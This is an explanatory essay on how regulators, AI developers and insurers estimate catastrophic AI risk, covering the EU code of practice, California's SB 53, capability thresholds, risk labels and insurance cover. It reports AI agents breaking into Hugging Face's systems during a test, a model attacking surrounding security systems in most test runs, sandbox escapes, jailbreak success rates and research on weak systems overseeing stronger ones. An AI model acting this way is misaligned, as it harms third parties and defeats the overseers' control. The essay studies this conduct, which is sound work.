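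Their answer is to choose contrasting features in advance and publish them, so that others can see the bias and propose a different set. That doesn't remove the need to choose. A better defence is that analysts can report the conditions under which a policy fails instead of counting failures. Those conditions stay the same however many similar futures somebody adds. In the example, going ahead fails if the chance of danger is 20 per cent but not if it is 5 per cent.

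With this method, the minister needs only to judge which side of a boundary the danger is likely to be on, which is easier than estimating the probability of catastrophe. That judgement still requires some view of what is probable, and she must still decide how seriously to take a 20 per cent chance of danger. She also can't test a policy against futures that no one has imagined.

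## How do laws, AI developers and insurers use estimates now?

The European Union and California both expect AI developers to assess catastrophic dangers, but neither requires a numerical estimate. In practice, decisions about the most advanced models depend mainly on tests of what a model can do, and much less on estimates of how likely a disaster is.

### A probability in words

The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) commits them to a sequence of steps:

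1. Identify the severe, large-scale harms a model could cause, and write scenarios for each.
2. Test the model, and model how each harm would happen.
3. Estimate the probability and severity of each harm.
4. Compare the results with criteria chosen in advance, allow a safety margin, and decide whether to proceed.

The third step requires a probability, but it need not be a number. The estimate may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The code's examples include a single word, such as "moderate", a grid that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros.

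Developers who sign the code must always consider four dangers: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. They therefore have to estimate even the probability of losing control of a model, but they can write "unlikely", which is better than forcing them to invent a percentage. But two companies could both write "unlikely" when one means 1 in 5 and the other 1 in 10,000, so the word is of little use to a regulator unless the company says what range it covers.

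The fourth step relies on tiers, which developers must define by a model's capabilities and be able to measure. They may also include risk estimates in the definition. One tier might be the ability to guide a beginner through making a known pathogen. At least one tier must be beyond what the current model can do, and developers must estimate when they will reach it. They may give this estimate as a probability distribution. Unlike a p(doom), the forecast can be checked within a few years.

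The safety margin has to allow for the possibility that a model will improve after its assessment, that testers will fail to bring out its full abilities, or that users will get around its safeguards. Suppose a company considers a score of 50 per cent on a hacking test too dangerous, and its models usually gain ten percentage points on that test in the six months after release. The company should then stop at 40 per cent. The code lets the developer choose the size of the margin, but says the choice should take into account how accurate similar assessments have been.

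Developers also have to report the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for proceeding would no longer hold. These conditions work like the signposts in robust decision making. The code also invokes the precautionary principle where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment. The code is therefore better suited to Knightian uncertainty than the Act's definition of risk would suggest.

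Jackson and colleagues find that the Act, California's law and the commitments 16 AI developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul all recommend assessing severe risks but mostly do not specify how.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California enacted its law, Senate Bill 53, in September 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. In that incident, a model must also do at least one of the following:

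- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

*California's SB 53*, a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, lists the deaths or damage and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives. Under the law itself, though, a danger counts only if it combines the deaths or damage with one of the kinds of conduct. A model that evades its developer's control without risking such deaths or damage doesn't meet the definition.

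The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, but it doesn't say how probable a harm must be to count as "foreseeable" or "material". A one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster can easily be foreseeable, and a court might well consider it material if thousands of people could die. The Future of Privacy Forum contrasts this with the version of New York's RAISE Act then under discussion, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. If "probable" means more likely than not, almost no AI catastrophe that people now worry about would meet that standard.

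Slow social damage mostly falls outside California's definition, because the harm must come from a single incident. The accumulating harms Kasirzadeh describes could weaken a society for decades without any one of them injuring 50 people.

Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they define and assess the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The companies choose these thresholds themselves. They also publish summaries of their assessments and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the dangers from models they use internally.

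The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. This may discourage developers from publishing numerical estimates, because a company that published a chance of "1 in 10 million" would have to show that the figure was reasonable, while calling the risk "low" is much harder to prove false.

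From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly summaries of the safety incidents it has reviewed. In time, these could give analysts a reference class for some smaller failures. Analysts would also need to know how much people had used the models, because if incidents rise from ten to twenty while use grows tenfold, the rate of incidents has fallen.

### What a capability threshold measures

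A capability threshold deals with one part of a longer calculation. For a harm that a model would have to be able to bring about, the calculation is roughly:

P(harm) = P(the model is able) × P(someone or the model tries, given that) × P(safeguards fail, given both)

Developers can test the first part and some of the third before release, but they have much less evidence about how many people will try. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* therefore describes capability scores as "input parameters to a risk model, not the output". A threshold lets a company act on what it can test without calculating the rest.

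In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI sets measurable thresholds for dangerous abilities and promises not to release a model that reaches them until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

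On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for a forthcoming model, Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

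Someone could reasonably say "cannot rule out" at a credence of 5 per cent or 60 per cent. Taken literally, the phrase would apply to every model, since nobody can rule out a hidden ability, so OpenAI must have had some level of evidence in mind. The phrase still puts the burden of proof where Price wants it, because the company acted before it thought Astra had probably reached the threshold.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows that by 1 September the company believed Astra did meet it. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen that material in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws, during which Astra found and used two previously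 unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer running the browser.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI had become more confident in August that Astra was dangerous, but releasing it in September is consistent with that if the safeguards improved enough. The company wrote that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but attached no probability to that claim. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an earlier online critique of the framework, had objected that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" against misuse.

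OpenAI did publish some frequencies. In tests that used tricks to seek help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each trick had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker would also face other filters and might lose the account. The refusal rates are useful for comparing the two models, but they don't measure the chance of a serious attack.

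In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. Astra's result is more reassuring if there were many runs. No attempts in 20 independent runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 per cent, while none in 1,000 would lower that limit to about 0.3 per cent.

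A threshold based only on ability can also miss how a model tends to behave. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not yet placed any model at the Critical level, the most dangerous category, and Astra was not involved. The agents attacked a real target because of what they were inclined to do in that test. The European code allows developers to include such tendencies in their tiers, and this incident gives them good reason to do so.

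### Changes since the summer

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began revising its framework in August, and that its new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. The company could decide that this overhead was worthwhile without quantifying the danger.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. By then the company had also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It had held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for more safety work, and now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. This rule is a fixed requirement, like a reactor's second cooling system, and applies however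 unlikely anyone thinks an escape is. At each stage, reviewers judge whether the combined protections are "sufficient", so the acceptable probability is again unstated.

Soon afterwards, OpenAI's leaders proposed a more unusual measure, shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed each limit. A few hours before OpenAI's proposal, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had put forward ideas for laws on the pace of AI development.

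The limits would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-ten probability would have a perplexity of 10, and better predictors have lower scores. The score is calculated from the probabilities of words, not of harm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. As with other capability thresholds, somebody would still have to judge how dangerous a model with a given score is.

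### "Very low" and "low"

Anthropic describes some dangers in words that sound more like probabilities. In July 2026, its system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports on the model's abilities and safety, called alignment risk "very low". In September, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 called misalignment risk "low".

Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" doesn't show how much the probability rose, or whether it rose at all. On a scale where each step up means ten times the probability, the change could be from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. On the climate panel's scale, "very unlikely" and "unlikely" overlap, and both fit a probability of 5 per cent. If Anthropic's words overlapped in the same way, the label could change without any change in the probability.

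The labels may not measure the same thing either. "Alignment risk" and "misalignment risk" both suggest harm from an AI system that pursues the wrong goals, but an assessment can cover one model or every model a company runs, before or after safeguards. It can estimate the chance of a catastrophe or only of an action that makes one more likely. Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4, published in 2025, used "very low" for the risk of actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes. The chance of such an action differs from the chance of a catastrophe, because most such actions might not lead to one.

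Even if the scope stayed the same, a higher label could mean that the newer model behaves worse, or that better tests revealed a problem the older one also had. The change justifies looking at what evidence Anthropic gained between July and September, but it is a poor basis for calculating how much p(doom) has risen. Readers could compare the labels properly if each came with the harm and period it covers, the safeguards assumed and a rough range of probabilities.

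### Should companies have to calculate the risk?

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) proposes making the missing probability explicit through risk thresholds, which directly limit how likely a given harm may be. For example, an AI system might be allowed to add no more than a set number of percentage points to the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of damage.

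Suppose a government will accept an increase of at most 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a $10 billion cyberattack. Analysts think that a model able to write parts of an attack would add 0.02 points, and one able to run the whole attack by itself would add 0.5. An AI company would set its capability threshold somewhere below the ability to run the whole attack, and test each new model against that threshold.

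This lets outsiders see why the threshold is where it is. Without a stated limit on the risk, they can't tell whether a company that raises a capability threshold is responding to better safeguards or tolerating more danger. But the 0.02 and the 0.5 are estimates. If the first should have been 0.2, the company would release models that pass every test but exceed the government's limit.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung accept that risk estimates are not yet reliable enough to decide such cases directly. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They also think regulators should eventually set the acceptable level of risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes a system that would rely more on estimates. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the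 results, and regulators would compare them with a limit set in advance before allowing a release. This could work sooner for some kinds of cybercrime than for loss of control, because auditors could check the arithmetic in a loss-of-control estimate but would have no way to verify its inputs.

In May 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark told the *Guardian* that AI companies should calculate the probability that a highly advanced AI escapes human control, and that feeling good about their systems was not enough. He named this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the first atomic bomb. Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, physicists had considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton later told her he would have stopped the project if the chance had been above about three in a million.

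The physicists could use theories they had tested in other ways to work out whether a burning patch of air would lose energy faster than nuclear reactions supplied it, but Tegmark's figure isn't based on such a theory.

Tegmark's own estimate was about 90 per cent. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which he had worked on with Joshua Engels and others, studied how well a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one. It measured the systems' strength with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect about 91 per cent of the points. With a 400-point gap, the supervisor succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in a debating game, but only 9.4 per cent in a strategy game.

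These measurements give some reason to doubt that weak systems can supervise much stronger ones. To turn them into a probability that humanity loses control, one also has to guess how large the gap in ability will be, how closely the games resemble real supervision, and whether a single failure would be fatal. The result could be almost any probability, depending on those guesses.

Tegmark hopes that if several companies calculated the figure and agreed, governments would be willing to set common safety rules. But companies that want to release their models have a reason to choose assumptions that give a low figure. Asking them to publish their calculations would still be worthwhile, because others could then replace the doubtful inputs. If a company answered that it could not calculate the figure, that would also be important for the public to know.

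### What insurers will cover

Insurers have more reason than most to find out whether a loss is calculable, because they lose money when they get it wrong. Roger Spitz, a writer on strategic foresight, argues in the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Redefining uncertainty in our unpredictable world* (2026) that their traditional methods, which price risks from past data, are failing because "there is no data on the future". Insurers have no data on future house fires either, but they price those successfully. His argument applies better to AI, which changes the pattern of losses, but he offers no evidence of how insurers treat AI claims.

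The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that insurers were doing several things at once:

- **Pricing some losses.** Insurers at the Lloyd's of London market began to offer cover, developed by a company called Armilla, for mistakes by chatbots and other AI tools. It could pay out if, for example, a chatbot that had given correct answers 95 per cent of the time fell to 85 per cent.
- **Capping others.** A broker described terms from the insurer QBE that limited payments for fines under the AI Act to 2.5 per cent of the total cover.
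- **Excluding others altogether.** WR Berkley, Great American and AIG asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that leave out liabilities from AI. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at the time.

Armilla's example is close to a risk in the narrow sense, since someone can measure a chatbot's accuracy before and after. An insurer can have good reasons to refuse a risk even when it knows the exact probability, so the exclusions don't prove that other AI losses are incalculable.

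Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1 per cent chance a year of a $1 million claim. The expected total is $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will almost always be between $70 million and $130 million, and an insurer can plan for that. If the companies all use the same AI model and any failure affects all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The expected loss is the same and the probability is equally well known, but a $10 billion payout could bankrupt the insurer.

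The *Financial Times* found signs that this was a large part of the problem. Chubb agreed to cover some AI losses but not "widespread" incidents that would affect many customers at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could bear a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous losses caused by one provider's mistake.

Insurers may also decline to offer a policy because too few people would buy it. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to insure against harm to others that far exceeds that amount. Nobody could claim on insurance against human extinction, so the absence of such a policy is no evidence about the probability of extinction, or about whether anyone could calculate it.

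An insurer can sell a policy without having calculated the risk well. It can charge a wide margin for what it doesn't know, limit the payout, and change the price when the policy is renewed a year later. These terms limit how much it loses if its estimate is wrong. Someone who releases a dangerous AI system can't limit everyone else's losses in the same way.
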